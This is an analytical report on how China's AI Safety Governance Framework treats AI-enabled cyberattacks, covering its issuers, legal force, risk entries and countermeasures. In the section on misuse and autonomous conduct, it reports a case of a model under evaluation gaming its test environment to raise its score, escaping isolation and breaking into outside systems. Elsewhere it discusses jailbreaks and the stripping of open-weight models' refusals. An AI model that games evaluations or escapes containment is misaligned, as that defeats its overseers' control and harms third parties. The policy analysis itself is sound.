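# AI-enabled cyberattacks in China's AI Safety Governance Framework: what versions 1.0 and 2.0 say and what became binding

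## Who issues the Framework and what legal force it has

The AI Safety Governance Framework (人工智能安全治理框架) is a Chinese policy document that lists risks from artificial intelligence and pairs them with countermeasures. National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which drafts China's cybersecurity standards and many of its AI standards, published version 1.0 in September 2024 and has released a new version every September since. All three versions list AI-enabled cyberattacks as a risk. The Framework is advisory, so ignoring it does not in itself break Chinese law. Its contents can become binding if Chinese authorities adopt them in standards, regulations or statutes. Whether a text is binding therefore depends on who issued it and what kind of text it is.

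### The CAC, TC260 and CNCERT/CC

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet, data and much of AI. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call it the country's most powerful regulator in those fields. NPC Observer (2023), a website that follows China's national legislature, classes it as a regulatory agency with authority to issue and enforce binding rules. The CAC did not use that authority for any version of the Framework. It guided the work and announced the results, but left publication to TC260. When version 1.0 came out, CAC bureau director Gao Lin still called it one of the government's "landmark achievements", according to MLex's *Update to China's AI framework* (2024).

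Xinhua's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024) notes that the Standardization Administration, China's national standards agency, formed TC260. Sheehan and Singer describe the committee as an organisation under the CAC, China's internet regulator. Both descriptions have some basis, since TC260 drafts national standards for the standards agency but worked on the Framework under the CAC's guidance.

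The National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team/Coordination Center of China (CNCERT/CC) played its largest part in version 2.0. According to the CAC's announcement, which the newsletter Geopolitechs translated in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, CNCERT/CC organised the AI institutions, research institutes and companies that wrote that version. Sheehan and Singer found Alibaba and Huawei among the companies in the acknowledgements. TC260 led the work on version 1.0 and again on version 3.0 in 2026. The official notice for version 3.0, in Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), lists the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own Data and Technology Support Centre as drafters. It does not name CNCERT/CC, but it also mentions institutes and companies without naming them, so CNCERT/CC may still have taken part.

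All three releases took place during China's annual cybersecurity week. Xinhua reported the first from Guangzhou, and *New AI safety governance framework unveiled* (Jiang, 2025) reported the second from Kunming.

| Version | Release date | Occasion | Lead drafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9 September 2024 | Cybersecurity week, main forum | TC260 |
| 2.0 | 15 September 2025 | Cybersecurity week, main forum | CNCERT/CC |
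| 3.0 | 14 September 2026 | Cybersecurity week, opening ceremony | TC260 |

The choice of occasion bears on a dispute about whom the Framework is for. If TC260 wrote it mainly for foreign governments, it is a piece of diplomacy and a poor guide to future Chinese rules. Sheehan and Singer concluded that version 2.0 is mainly for a domestic audience. They noted that version 1.0 had already led to Chinese standards, and that the CAC launched version 2.0 at a domestic event a week before the United Nations General Assembly, where China presented a different AI initiative. As evidence for a foreign audience, they considered that TC260 published official English translations of versions 1.0 and 2.0, and that version 2.0 presents its predecessor as a way to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese government proposal to other states. China has still used the Framework in diplomacy.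 PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reports that a Foreign Ministry spokesman cited version 3.0 the day after it appeared, when reporters asked him about the dangers of AI.

### Chinese instruments in order of force

Six kinds of instrument matter for AI developers in China. The table runs from the weakest to the strongest.

| Instrument | Issuer | Who must follow it |
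|---|---|---|
| Technical document | TC260 | Nobody |
| Practice guideline | TC260's secretariat | Nobody |
| GB/T standard (recommended) | Standardization Administration | Companies that publicly declare that they apply it |
| GB standard (mandatory) | State Council, or an agency with its authorisation | Everyone who makes, sells, imports or provides the product or service |
| Departmental measures | Ministries and regulators such as the CAC | Everyone whom the measures cover |
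| Statute | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Everyone whom the statute covers |

TC260 can issue technical documents on its own authority. *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?* (Geopolitechs, 2024) explains that such documents often lay the groundwork for a national standard or fill in while none exists. The security requirements for generative AI services began this way. A more recent example is TC260-005, a set of ethics guidelines for AI applications from May 2026, which the World Internet Conference (2026) describes as a "principle-based and reference technical document". It guides developers, service providers and users, and regulators may consult it. The guidelines add no legal duties of their own. On personal information and intellectual property, they refer readers to the applicable laws, according to *Translation of Official Interpretation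 of TC260-005 Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards.

A practice guideline has hardly any more legal force. The preface to a January 2026 draft, TC260's *网络安全标准实践指南——人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), defines practice guidelines as standards-related technical documents from the committee's secretariat that publicise cybersecurity standards and give guidance on putting them into practice. They differ from other technical documents in purpose, but people use the labels loosely. SESEC, for example, also calls TC260-005 a practice guideline.

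The state's standards system proper begins with GB/T standards. "GB" is short for *guobiao* (national standard), and "T" marks a standard as recommended. The governing statute is the Standardization Law, available in English as AppInChina's *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). Under it, a technical committee such as TC260 drafts a recommended standard, but only the national standards authority can issue one. The state "encourages" companies to adopt recommended standards (Article 2), but they may decline. If a company announces that it applies a standard, its products and services must meet the standard's technical requirements (Article 27), and it bears civil liability if they fall short (Article 36). Regulators also frequently use GB/T standards to judge compliance with binding legislation, as China Briefing points out, so a company that ignores one may have to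 show by other means that it meets the law.

GB standards, by contrast, are mandatory. Article 10 reserves mandatory standards for matters such as health, the safety of life and property, national security and the environment. Article 25 forbids anyone to manufacture, sell, import or provide a product or service that does not comply. Violators face civil liability, an entry in their credit record and, in serious cases, prosecution. The State Council, China's cabinet, has the power to approve these standards and may delegate it. TC260 may draft them if the responsible department asks it to.

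Departmental measures are legislation by the executive. Article 14 of the *Organic Law of the State Council of the People's Republic of China* (China Daily, 2024) lists the bodies that may make them: the departments that constitute the State Council, its directly affiliated institutions with administrative functions, and other institutions that the law designates. A standards committee is not among these bodies, but the CAC has the power to make such measures. In July 2023, it and six other departments issued interim measures on generative AI services, which Geopolitechs calls China's first legal regulation of AI.

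Statutes rank highest, followed by the State Council's administrative regulations and then departmental measures. The amended Cybersecurity Law is a statute, as is the Standardization Law, which gives GB standards their force. GB standards rank below departmental measures and have a narrower scope, but within that scope they bind manufacturers just as firmly.

The Framework is at the lowest level of legal force. The CAC's announcement calls version 2.0 a "technical document" of TC260. Outside readers had already interpreted version 1.0 the same way. For example, *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, by the lawyer Mark (2024), described it as non-binding guidance for developers, service providers and users. Version 3.0 names only TC260 on its title page, with no regulator as co-issuer. English-language databases can give a different impression. AGORA's *AI Safety Governance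 Framework v1.0 (TC260)* (2024), an entry in a collection of AI laws and policies, lists version 1.0 as "enacted", a term better suited to a statute than to a committee's advice.

Geopolitechs explains the CAC's use of guidance, despite its power to make rules, by saying that it has grown cautious about new binding law since its generative AI rules and that yearly updates through TC260 let it keep its influence in the meantime. The legislature has been cautious as well. China Briefing notes that China dropped a comprehensive AI law from its 2025 legislative agenda and turned to pilots, standards and narrower rules. Under these conditions, a technical document can serve as a first draft of later obligations. Sheehan and Singer compare version 2.0 with the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and expect China to turn its guidance into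 binding standards and regulatory tools much faster. Their forecast is about the Chinese system as a whole, so it does not show that any particular item in the Framework, including cyberattacks, is likely to become law. Drafters may write rules for some risks and leave others as guidance.

### *Anquan*: safety and security

The Chinese word translated as "safety" in the Framework's title, *anquan* (安全), also means "security". Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) distinguishes safety, which concerns the prevention of harm in general, from security, which usually implies an adversary. An aircraft with a faulty engine is unsafe, for example, whereas an airport is insecure if it lets armed passengers through.

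The title page of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) translates *anquan* as "Safety" in the document's name and as part of "Cybersecurity" in the committee's name. English readers therefore see two subjects, although the Chinese uses the same word in both names. Xinhua's English report of September 2024 instead calls it a "security governance" framework, then lists being prudent "to ensure safety" among its principles. Mark also uses "Security" in the title.

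TC260 supplied the English text of *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), so the word "Safety" in the official English title is its own choice. The word can mislead readers who know "AI safety" as a field concerned chiefly with systems behaving in ways their makers did not intend. The Framework uses "safety risk" to cover both faulty models and criminals using working ones, so it lists cyberattacks alongside biased training data. The English word alone therefore does little to show whether a passage deals with accidents or attackers, and readers have to judge from the harm it describes.

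### Misuse and autonomous conduct

AI can take part in a cyberattack in two ways. In misuse, a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm. For example, someone who cannot program might tell a model in plain language to break into a company's network, and the model finds the weak point and writes the code. In autonomous conduct, an AI system takes harmful action without a person directing or supervising it. Version 3.0 describes a case from industry reports in which a model under evaluation, without being asked to attack anything, exploited flaws in the test environment to raise its score, escaped its isolation and broke into real systems outside.

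Misuse differs from autonomous conduct in where the decision to attack came from, regardless of how much work the machine does. A criminal who releases a program that picks its own targets and spreads by itself is still misusing it, because a person chose to attack. Misuse leaves a human attacker to identify and punish, and a provider can try to detect and refuse that person's requests. When the conduct is autonomous, there may be no ill-intentioned human. Responsibility then has to fall on those who built or deployed the system, if it falls on anyone, and the useful precautions are limits on the system's permissions, isolation from outside networks and a reliable way to stop it.

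Uplift is how much more an attacker can do with an AI system's help than without it. An experienced hacker who saves an afternoon gains little, whereas a beginner who completes an attack that was previously out of reach gains a great deal, even if the attack is unremarkable. Version 3.0 claims uplift when it states that AI greatly lowers the technical threshold for cyberattacks. A group of scientists and governance experts that included Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell went further at a London meeting in April 2026. They warned that on current trends non-state groups with limited technical ability could gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, according to Tsinghua AIR's summary, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). This is an expert forecast, not a measurement, which would need trials of attackers with and without the model. Uplift also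 does not apply when an AI system acts autonomously, because there is no attacker to help.

How much a developer can do about either problem depends on how it releases the model. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and run and alter the model on their own machines. Chinese documents usually call such models "open-source" (开源). The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters on its own servers, so it can watch requests, cut off a user and fix a fault for everybody at once. The developer of an open-weight model has no such control over downloaded copies. Version 3.0 notes that others may remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards of open models, and that no one can push a fix to all the copies. It also criticises closed models because their safety rules are opaque and hard for outsiders to audit. The practical difference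 is still large for an attacker, because someone with the skill and computing power can retrain an open-weight model to remove the refusals its developer trained into it.

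## Version 1.0 (September 2024): cyberattacks listed twice

TC260's version 1.0 is just under thirty pages long in the official English translation. It begins with general principles and a list of risks, then sets out technical and governance measures, and safety guidelines for model developers, service providers, users in key sectors and the general public. A table at the end matches each risk with countermeasures. Cyberattacks appear twice in the risk list, once as a common form of abuse and once alongside nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The table gives the two entries different countermeasures, none of them specific to cyberattacks.

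### Inherent and application risks

TC260 sorts 26 risks into inherent risks, which come from the technology itself, and application risks, which come from how people use it. The China Media Project translates the Chinese term for inherent risks (内生安全风险) as "endemic" risks.

| Branch | Category | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Models and algorithms | 6 | Bias, unreliable output, adversarial attack |
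| Inherent | Data | 4 | Poisoned training data, data leakage |
| Inherent | AI systems | 3 | Backdoors, supply chain disruption |
| Application | Cyberspace | 5 | Harmful content, abuse for cyberattacks |
| Application | Real-world | 3 | Ordinary crime, misuse of dual-use items |
| Application | Cognitive | 2 | "Information cocoons", cognitive warfare |
| Application | Ethical | 3 | Discrimination, uncontrollable AI |

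Version 1.0 lists cyberattacks under both inherent risks and application risks. The inherent risks include attacks on the AI system itself, in which attackers steal or alter a model's parameters, poison its training data, mislead it with specially crafted inputs, or exploit backdoors in the software used to build it. The application risks include attacks that use AI as a tool, usually against someone else's computer.

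This difference affects which precautions work. A company can protect its own model by securing its servers and checking its data. To protect other people from one of its customers, it has to restrict what that customer can do with the model, or watch for abuse and intervene.

The list does not rank the risks. DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024), a law firm's summary, notes that version 1.0 identifies areas where AI could cause harm but not how severe the harm would be. The EU's AI Act, by comparison, sorts AI systems into four risk levels with different requirements for each. Version 1.0 therefore gives a password-cracking tool and a missile design the same standing, and readers have to infer from the wording which worried the drafters more.

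### The cyberattack entry and the dual-use entry

Item 3.2.1(d), "Risks of abuse for cyberattacks", is one of the five cyberspace risks. TC260 names six techniques for which attackers can use AI:

- finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software that let an outsider in;
- cracking passwords;
- writing malicious code;
- sending phishing emails, which trick people into revealing a password or opening a harmful file;
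- scanning networks for machines that are open to attack; and
- social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving access or information.

According to the entry, AI can automate attacks or make them more efficient, which lowers the threshold for attackers and makes defence harder. Saying that AI lowers the threshold is a claim of uplift, but TC260 gives no evidence for it and no way to measure it. The entry covers both small uplift, such as faster password cracking for experienced attackers, and large uplift, such as ready-made malicious code for beginners.

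The entry's heading concerns abuse, which means a person has chosen to attack, so the word "automatic" does not refer to autonomous conduct. TC260 covers AI that escapes human control in a separate entry, under ethical risks.

Item 3.2.2(c), listed among the real-world risks, covers the misuse of dual-use items and technologies, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. TC260 warns of serious risks to national security, economic security and public health, and gives two examples. AI could greatly reduce the skill that non-experts need to make or use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. It could also design cyber weapons that automatically find and exploit vulnerabilities and attack a wide range of targets.

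| | Cyberattack entry, 3.2.1(d) | Dual-use entry, 3.2.2(c) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Easier attacks and harder defence | Serious risks to national security, economic security and public health |
| Actor | Anyone who abuses AI, including people who previously lacked the skill | Unspecified for cyber weapons; non-experts for the other weapons |
| Scale | Unspecified | A wide range of potential targets |
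| Technical measures in the table | 4.2.1(a) | 4.2.2(a) and 4.2.2(b) |

The dual-use entry describes the greater harm but is less clear about who would cause it. The phrase about non-experts applies only to nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The clause on cyber weapons names no human actor, so it could refer to a criminal group, a lone beginner or a state. The cyberattack entry implies that less skilled people can now attack, but does not mention damage on a national scale. Neither entry names foreign governments, although under one of the inherent risks TC260 blames "certain countries" for disrupting the AI supply chain.

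As a result, version 1.0 does not directly describe an unskilled attacker causing damage on a national scale. The scientists who met in London in April 2026 had this combination in mind when they warned of risks to critical infrastructure, as Tsinghua AIR reported.

The two entries also overlap. Suppose a gang uses AI to find a flaw in widely used office software and then locks the files of every company that runs it. The gang has exploited a vulnerability, as in the cyberattack entry, and hit a wide range of targets with an automated tool, as in the dual-use entry. TC260 sets no number of victims or amount of damage that separates the two. Neighbouring entries could also apply. Item 3.2.1(b) covers realistic fake voices and faces that defeat identity checks, and item 3.2.2(b) covers the creation of tools for crime.

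The dual-use entry closely matches a definition in US President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* on AI (2023), issued just over ten months before version 1.0. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by the serious risk it could pose to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. Its examples included models that help non-experts "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" certain weapons, and models that enable powerful cyber operations by automatically discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities. TC260's entry uses the same four verbs in the same order and the same phrase, "a wide range of potential targets", but adds missiles and omits radiological weapons. TC260 does not cite the order, so the resemblance suggests borrowing but does not prove it.

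The Biden administration used its definition to decide which developers had to report to the government, including on any tests they had run of a model's ability to find software vulnerabilities and develop ways to exploit them. Version 1.0 uses similar language only to describe a risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that a later order rescinded the American requirement on 20 January 2025.

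### What the countermeasure table assigns

Each row of the countermeasure table lists one risk, followed by the numbers of the technical measures that address it. The last column gives broader governance measures, which apply to whole groups of risks.

TC260 assigns the cyberattack entry a single technical measure, item 4.2.1(a). It recommends a mechanism to stop anyone from interfering or tampering with a model while it runs, so that its outputs remain reliable. This protects the model and the people who rely on it, but does little for third parties whom a user attacks with the model.

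For example, a fraudster might ask a chatbot to write a convincing fake bank email and then send it to thousands of people. The fraudster has not tampered with the chatbot, and its output is reliable in that it does what the fraudster wanted. A provider could follow item 4.2.1(a) fully and its chatbot could still write the email. The measure could even help attackers, who also want a model that works properly.

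On a more generous reading, item 4.2.1(a) would stop some attackers. TC260 also assigns the item to the risk of harmful content, where it warns that a model without robust security mechanisms may respond to harmful inputs with illegal or damaging information. The "protection mechanism" could therefore include filters on user input, and "interference" could include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals.

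This reading has two problems. The China Media Project's direct translation from the Chinese gives the measure's aim as preventing "untrustworthy results" caused by interference and tampering, and malicious code that works as intended is not an untrustworthy result. Many attackers also don't need a jailbreak, because their requests look innocent. For example, an intruder may ask for the same scanning program as a network administrator.

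The risk and measure probably match poorly because of how TC260 built the table. It pairs each category of risk only with the section of measures that has the corresponding number. The five cyberspace risks in 3.2.1 therefore share the two measures in 4.2.1, which are the protection mechanism and a safeguard for sensitive personal information and important data. The advice to remove features open to abuse is in 4.2.2, among the measures for real-world risks, so it doesn't appear in the cyberattack row.

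Other rows in TC260's table are poorly matched for the same reason. The only technical measure listed for AI errors in finance, transport or medicine is tracing the end use of AI systems, which the drafters wrote with weapons in mind. Compliance with export controls appears beside poisoned training data. TC260 therefore probably did not choose tamper protection after considering how to stop cyber misuse. Still, a company using the table as a checklist would find nothing in the cyberattack row about its own customers.

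#### Measures for dual-use misuse

The dual-use entry has two technical measures. In item 4.2.2(a), TC260 advises limiting services according to how people actually use them, cutting features that might be abused, and keeping AI systems from providing services beyond their preset scope. This could restrict someone trying to use AI for a cyberattack. For instance, a shop's customer service chatbot doesn't need to write programs, so its provider can block requests for code without any loss to shoppers.

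The advice is harder to apply to a general-purpose assistant or a programming tool. The preset scope of such a product may include almost any kind of software, and security staff need many of the same features as attackers. When version 1.0 was released, China Daily (2024) quoted Liu Hui, vice-president of the Chinese security company Topsec, as saying that AI could improve the detection of malicious and unknown threats. Removing every feature that an attacker might abuse would also take useful tools away from defenders. TC260 does not explain how to weigh that loss against the risk of abuse, or whether a provider could offer a sensitive feature only to verified security professionals.

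In item 4.2.2(b), TC260 wants the end use of AI systems to be traceable, to prevent high-risk uses "such as" the manufacture of weapons of mass destruction, and lists nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The item does not mention cyber weapons, but "such as" leaves room for other uses, so a provider could choose to extend the measure to them.

Tracing would also work differently for cyber weapons. Someone building a chemical weapon still needs materials and equipment after the AI system has answered, which gives the authorities other chances to notice. A cyber weapon is software, and the model's answer may already contain most of it. If the provider learns about the end use only after an attack, it is too late to protect the first victims.

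A third measure could have applied to the dual-use entry. In item 4.1.2(c), TC260 recommends excluding sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles from training data, so that a model learns less about them. The item does not mention cyber weapons, and the table places it beside poisoned training data and data leakage instead of dual-use misuse. DLA Piper says developers "must" exclude this data, but the item is only a recommendation in an advisory document.

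TC260 gives no reason for leaving cyber weapons out of this item. One plausible explanation is that the relevant knowledge is hard to separate from ordinary programming. Developers want models that can write code and repair faulty software, and the ability to recognise a flaw helps with both repairing and exploiting it. Data on making a nerve agent has far fewer everyday uses, so developers can remove it with less loss of useful abilities.

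TC260 lists cyber weapons alongside other weapons when it describes the danger, but omits them from both items that name particular weapons to guard against. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, reached a similar conclusion about advanced AI risks in general. It wrote in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, that the technical measures "largely lack provisions" aimed at the misuse of biological weapons and cyberattacks or at uncontrollable AI. TC260 does cover biological weapons in the two items on training data and end use, but the nearest equivalent for cyberattacks is its general advice to cut features open to abuse.

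### Other measures that could reach a cyber misuser

The governance measures in chapter 5 and the guidelines for service providers in chapter 6 might fill some of the gap. The table includes the governance measures but not the guidelines, so anyone who reads only the table would miss the passages that deal most directly with abusive customers.

#### Registration and control of users

The table lists item 5.1 as a governance measure for all application risks, including both cyber entries. Under this item, TC260 proposes to classify and grade AI systems and test them according to their level of risk. It would register systems that reach "a certain threshold" of computing and reasoning capacity, as well as systems in particular industries, and require them to have safety protection from design to maintenance.

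The authorities would learn from registration which powerful systems exist and who runs them, but not which users are planning an attack. Registration's value against cyber misuse would depend on accompanying protections, such as monitoring for suspicious requests, and TC260 does not specify any. A more promising part of item 5.1 proposes stronger end-use management and requirements for "specific users" to prevent abuse. Regulators could use such requirements to limit who has access to a tool that finds vulnerabilities, though TC260 does not give that example.

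The proposal has no numerical compute threshold. The Biden administration's 2023 executive order set one. Until officials set better criteria, developers had to report on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The order used the same figure, together with conditions on the data centre, to identify models that might be useful for malicious cyber activity. It told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained such models. Compute is a crude guide to what a model can do, but a numerical threshold lets a company check whether its model is covered, which TC260's reference to computing and "reasoning" capacity does not.

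DLA Piper treats item 5.1 as a proposal for future regulation whose thresholds had not yet been set. The firm also believes the proposal would narrow official oversight. It reads the rules at the time as requiring every AI system to be assessed and approved, whereas item 5.1 would apply only to systems above the threshold or in certain industries. If so, smaller models would receive less scrutiny than before, even though an attacker may not need the largest model to write a phishing email.

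The table's remaining governance measures for application risks are less direct. TC260 calls for labels on AI-generated content. A label might alert the recipient of a phishing email, but an attacker has good reason to remove it. TC260 also proposes a channel for public complaints about AI risks, which victims could use to report an attack if they knew it involved AI.

#### Sharing information about threats

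In item 5.7, TC260 proposes tracking AI-related vulnerabilities, threats and incidents, and setting up a system to share this information with developers and service providers. It also calls for emergency plans and drills. Sharing information could help against misuse, since a provider that noticed a group using its model to write malicious code could warn others before the group moved to their services.

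It is less certain that TC260 intended this use. In the table, item 5.7 appears only beside the inherent "risks from AI systems": backdoors, weaknesses in computing infrastructure and supply chain disruption. This placement suggests that the system is meant to warn developers about flaws in AI products, but the item's wording is broader and does not exclude reports about malicious users. TC260 does not name an agency to run the system or say whether providers may share the identities of suspected attackers.

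#### Incident reports and termination of service

In item 6.2(h), TC260 recommends that individual providers promptly report safety and security incidents, and vulnerabilities detected in the operation of AI systems, to the competent authorities. A break-in at the provider would clearly count as an incident, but a customer's use of the AI system to attack someone else might not, because the system could have operated normally throughout. TC260 does not define an incident, set a reporting deadline or identify the authorities.

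Item 6.2(i) comes closest to dealing directly with someone who misuses AI for cyberattacks. It recommends that providers reserve the right in their contracts to take corrective measures or end the service early when they detect misuse. A provider could then close the account of a customer who was using its model to attack a company. The item does not recommend using this right in any particular case or say how quickly providers should act.

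The clause also works only if the provider detects the misuse. Item 6.2(f) recommends real-time monitoring of "operational security risks", which may mean threats to the service rather than crimes committed with it. An attacker who loses one account can open another or switch providers. Someone who runs a downloaded model may not be using a service that anyone can terminate.

Testing before release could show whether a model makes attackers significantly more capable. TC260 advises developers to test their models regularly, including in isolated sandboxes, but never specifically recommends testing for offensive cyber ability. *AI Policy in China*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a TC260 technical document from February 2024 that had already asked providers to pay attention to misuse in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. Neither that document nor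 the first draft of the national standard based on it, in May 2024, set concrete testing requirements for these risks.

The guidelines for potential victims are also limited, because they address only users of AI. TC260 advises operators of critical infrastructure to strengthen their network security so that attackers cannot compromise their AI systems, and it tells the general public to be careful about cybersecurity when using AI products. A hospital that has never bought an AI product can still be attacked with AI-written malicious code, but version 1.0 has no guidelines for it.

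### No thresholds or penalties

Version 1.0 sets no harm threshold for either cyber entry, such as a number of deaths, a sum of money or a degree of disruption above which a cyberattack requires special precautions. The theft of a single password falls under the cyberattack entry, just as an attack on thousands of companies might. This breadth suits a general list of risks, but it leaves each developer to decide how much cyber capability is too much.

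Version 1.0 is advisory and has no penalties. The China Media Project called it a roadmap, "or even a wishlist", for how the authorities wanted industry to think about AI safety, and expected later notices to settle the details.

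## Version 2.0 (September 2025): open models, risk grading and loss of control

Version 2.0 appeared a year after version 1.0 and still lists risks and pairs them with countermeasures. It adds a class of indirect social harms, a way to grade risks by seriousness, and fuller passages on open-weight models and on loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Several of these additions relate to cyberattacks, though mostly indirectly. Three English accounts of the revision, by SESEC, Geopolitechs, and Sheehan and Singer, describe no new countermeasure aimed specifically at people who use AI to attack computers.

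### From a list of risks to life-cycle guidelines

The CAC's announcement attributed the revision to rapid progress in AI over the preceding year. Geopolitechs names three developments: large models had evolved into agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision; lightweight open-source models had made the technology easier to adopt; and brain-computer interfaces were drawing closer. Agents and small open models matter most for cyberattacks. A chatbot can write malicious code on request, but an agent can also run it, diagnose failures and try again. With a small open model, an attacker can do this on a private computer, where no provider sees the requests.

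Geopolitechs compares version 1.0 to a declaration and version 2.0 to an instruction manual. The comparison fits the safety guidelines best. Version 1.0 gave separate advice to developers, providers and users, whereas version 2.0 organizes its advice by stage of an AI system's life cycle, as SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains. Geopolitechs counts over thirty measures across four stages. The measures it gives as examples would have very different effects on someone using a model to attack others.

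| Stage | Example from version 2.0 | Likely effect on cyber misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Ability to return to an earlier version | A developer could withdraw an update that makes attacks easier |
| Deployment | Checking third-party tools for vulnerabilities | Protects the AI system from intruders, but not other people from its users |
| Operation | Logging and watermarking | Logs could show who asked for an attack tool |
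| Use | Advice on sensitive data and overuse | Little or none |

Logging is probably the most useful of these measures because it gives investigators a record to follow after an attack. But to prevent an attack, someone has to examine requests as they arrive.

The new arrangement may also make it less clear who should act. Version 1.0's most direct advice on abusive customers was clearly addressed to service providers: its guidelines for them said they should reserve the right to end such customers' service. SESEC reports that the drafters revised that whole section. An AI system in operation may involve three companies: the one that trained the model, the one that sells access to it and the one that built it into a product. Advice for "the operation stage" does not by itself specify which of them should watch for attackers.

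Geopolitechs also lists explainability, adversarial training, watermarking and kill switches among version 2.0's technical measures. Of these, adversarial training could do the most against cyber misuse. It trains a model on hostile inputs so that similar inputs are less likely to mislead it later, and developers can use it to make refusals harder to bypass. It is less effective when a harmful request looks legitimate.

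### Derivative risks

Version 1.0 had two classes of risk, inherent and application risks. According to SESEC, version 2.0 adds a third, "derivative risks from AI applications", which covers the broader social and environmental effects of adopting AI on a large scale. The newsletter AI Safety in China also found only two classes in version 1.0. Geopolitechs says version 1.0 already had all three, which is wrong about the structure but partly right about the content, because version 1.0 mentioned some of the same concerns, such as changes to employment, under ethical risks.

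| Class | Source of the harm | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | The technology itself | Biased training data, leaks of personal information |
| Application | A particular use or failure of AI | Deepfakes, access to knowledge about weapons |
| Derivative | Widespread adoption of AI | Job losses, energy use, weaker independent learning |

The passage on labour shows how much the drafters expanded this material. Version 1.0 referred vaguely to changing "traditional views on employment", whereas version 2.0, as Sheehan and Singer quote it, predicts "a significant decline in demand for traditional labor". It also warns that relying on AI could weaken people's ability to learn, research and create for themselves, and that people could become emotionally dependent on systems that imitate human company.

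An AI-enabled cyberattack does not fit the derivative class well, since the harm comes directly from one person's use of a system. Some of its wider social effects might fit, for example if cheap and convincing fraud led many people to stop trusting online banking. The classification matters more when an AI system acts on its own. Geopolitechs lists AI that develops self-awareness beyond human control among the derivative risks, together with job losses and electricity use. The drafters therefore separate an AI system that escapes control from criminals' abuse of AI, even though both could lead to the same break-in.

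### Cyberattacks and the weapons entry

Version 1.0 listed cyberattacks as a common abuse and also listed cyber weapons alongside nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Version 2.0 still includes AI-enabled cyberattacks among its risks, but it may no longer group cyber weapons with weapons of mass destruction. Sheehan and Singer quote a warning of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons", which does not mention cyber weapons.

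The entry in version 2.0 may still cover cyber weapons even though its title omits them, since the explanation under a title can cover more than the title does. Version 1.0's title for the corresponding entry mentioned only dual-use items and technologies and named no weapons. The new title does show which weapons the drafters wanted readers to notice first. If the entry no longer covers cyber weapons, version 2.0 has lost the passage that most clearly linked AI-enabled cyberattacks with serious harm to national security, the economy and public health. A provider would then have less reason to treat help with a major cyberattack differently from help with a phishing email.

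"Loss of control" also has an unusual meaning in this title. It refers to dangerous knowledge spreading to the wrong people, a misuse problem that can occur even when the AI system works as its operator intends. Version 2.0 warns that "extremist groups and terrorists may be able to acquire relevant knowledge" through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model searches outside documents and uses what it finds in its answer. Version 1.0 referred more generally to non-experts.

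One countermeasure is to exclude sensitive material on these weapons from training data. A model can still retrieve the excluded documents, so a provider would also have to check the model's answers or restrict what it can search. Excluding data is even harder for cyberattacks, because public descriptions of software flaws help companies repair their systems, and a model that can search the internet will find new descriptions after its training ends.

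#### The arms control white paper

China's white paper on arms control, which the State Council Information Office released on 27 November 2025, does not mention risks from AI in its sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues. It does describe risks from the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals as "increasingly prominent", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. On military AI, it calls for human control of weapon systems and measures to limit proliferation.

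Concordia AI suggests that the paper may have singled out chemical weapons to draw attention to a workshop on AI and chemical safety. China had recently co-hosted it with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the international ban on these weapons. Leaving a risk out of this paper does not mean that the government dismisses it. Chinese government bodies have discussed AI-related biological and nuclear risks elsewhere, and Version 2.0 had warned about biological and nuclear weapons only ten weeks earlier.

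Experts at the World Internet Conference also distinguished cyberattacks from weapons of mass destruction in a report that November. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led about forty contributors. They noted that malicious uses of AI in cyberattacks were rising, but when they proposed joint international restrictions, the sensitive fields they named were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and missiles. Their proposals for shared early warning and emergency response could still cover a cyberattack serious enough to count as catastrophic.

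The three documents have different purposes, so they are weak evidence of a single Chinese policy. Still, in all three, cyberattacks are a recognised danger of AI but receive less attention than physical weapons in discussions of the worst outcomes.

### Open models and "malicious models"

Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models. The Chinese government has generally supported such models, and Chinese developers had released many in the preceding year. Version 2.0 identifies two dangers, which call for different precautions.

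One risk is the spread of defects. Companies often build products by adjusting an existing model, which is called fine-tuning. If the original model has a flaw, many later products may inherit it. For example, if a model regularly but unintentionally writes login code that an attacker can bypass, every programming assistant built on it might do the same, and the weakness could appear in thousands of websites.

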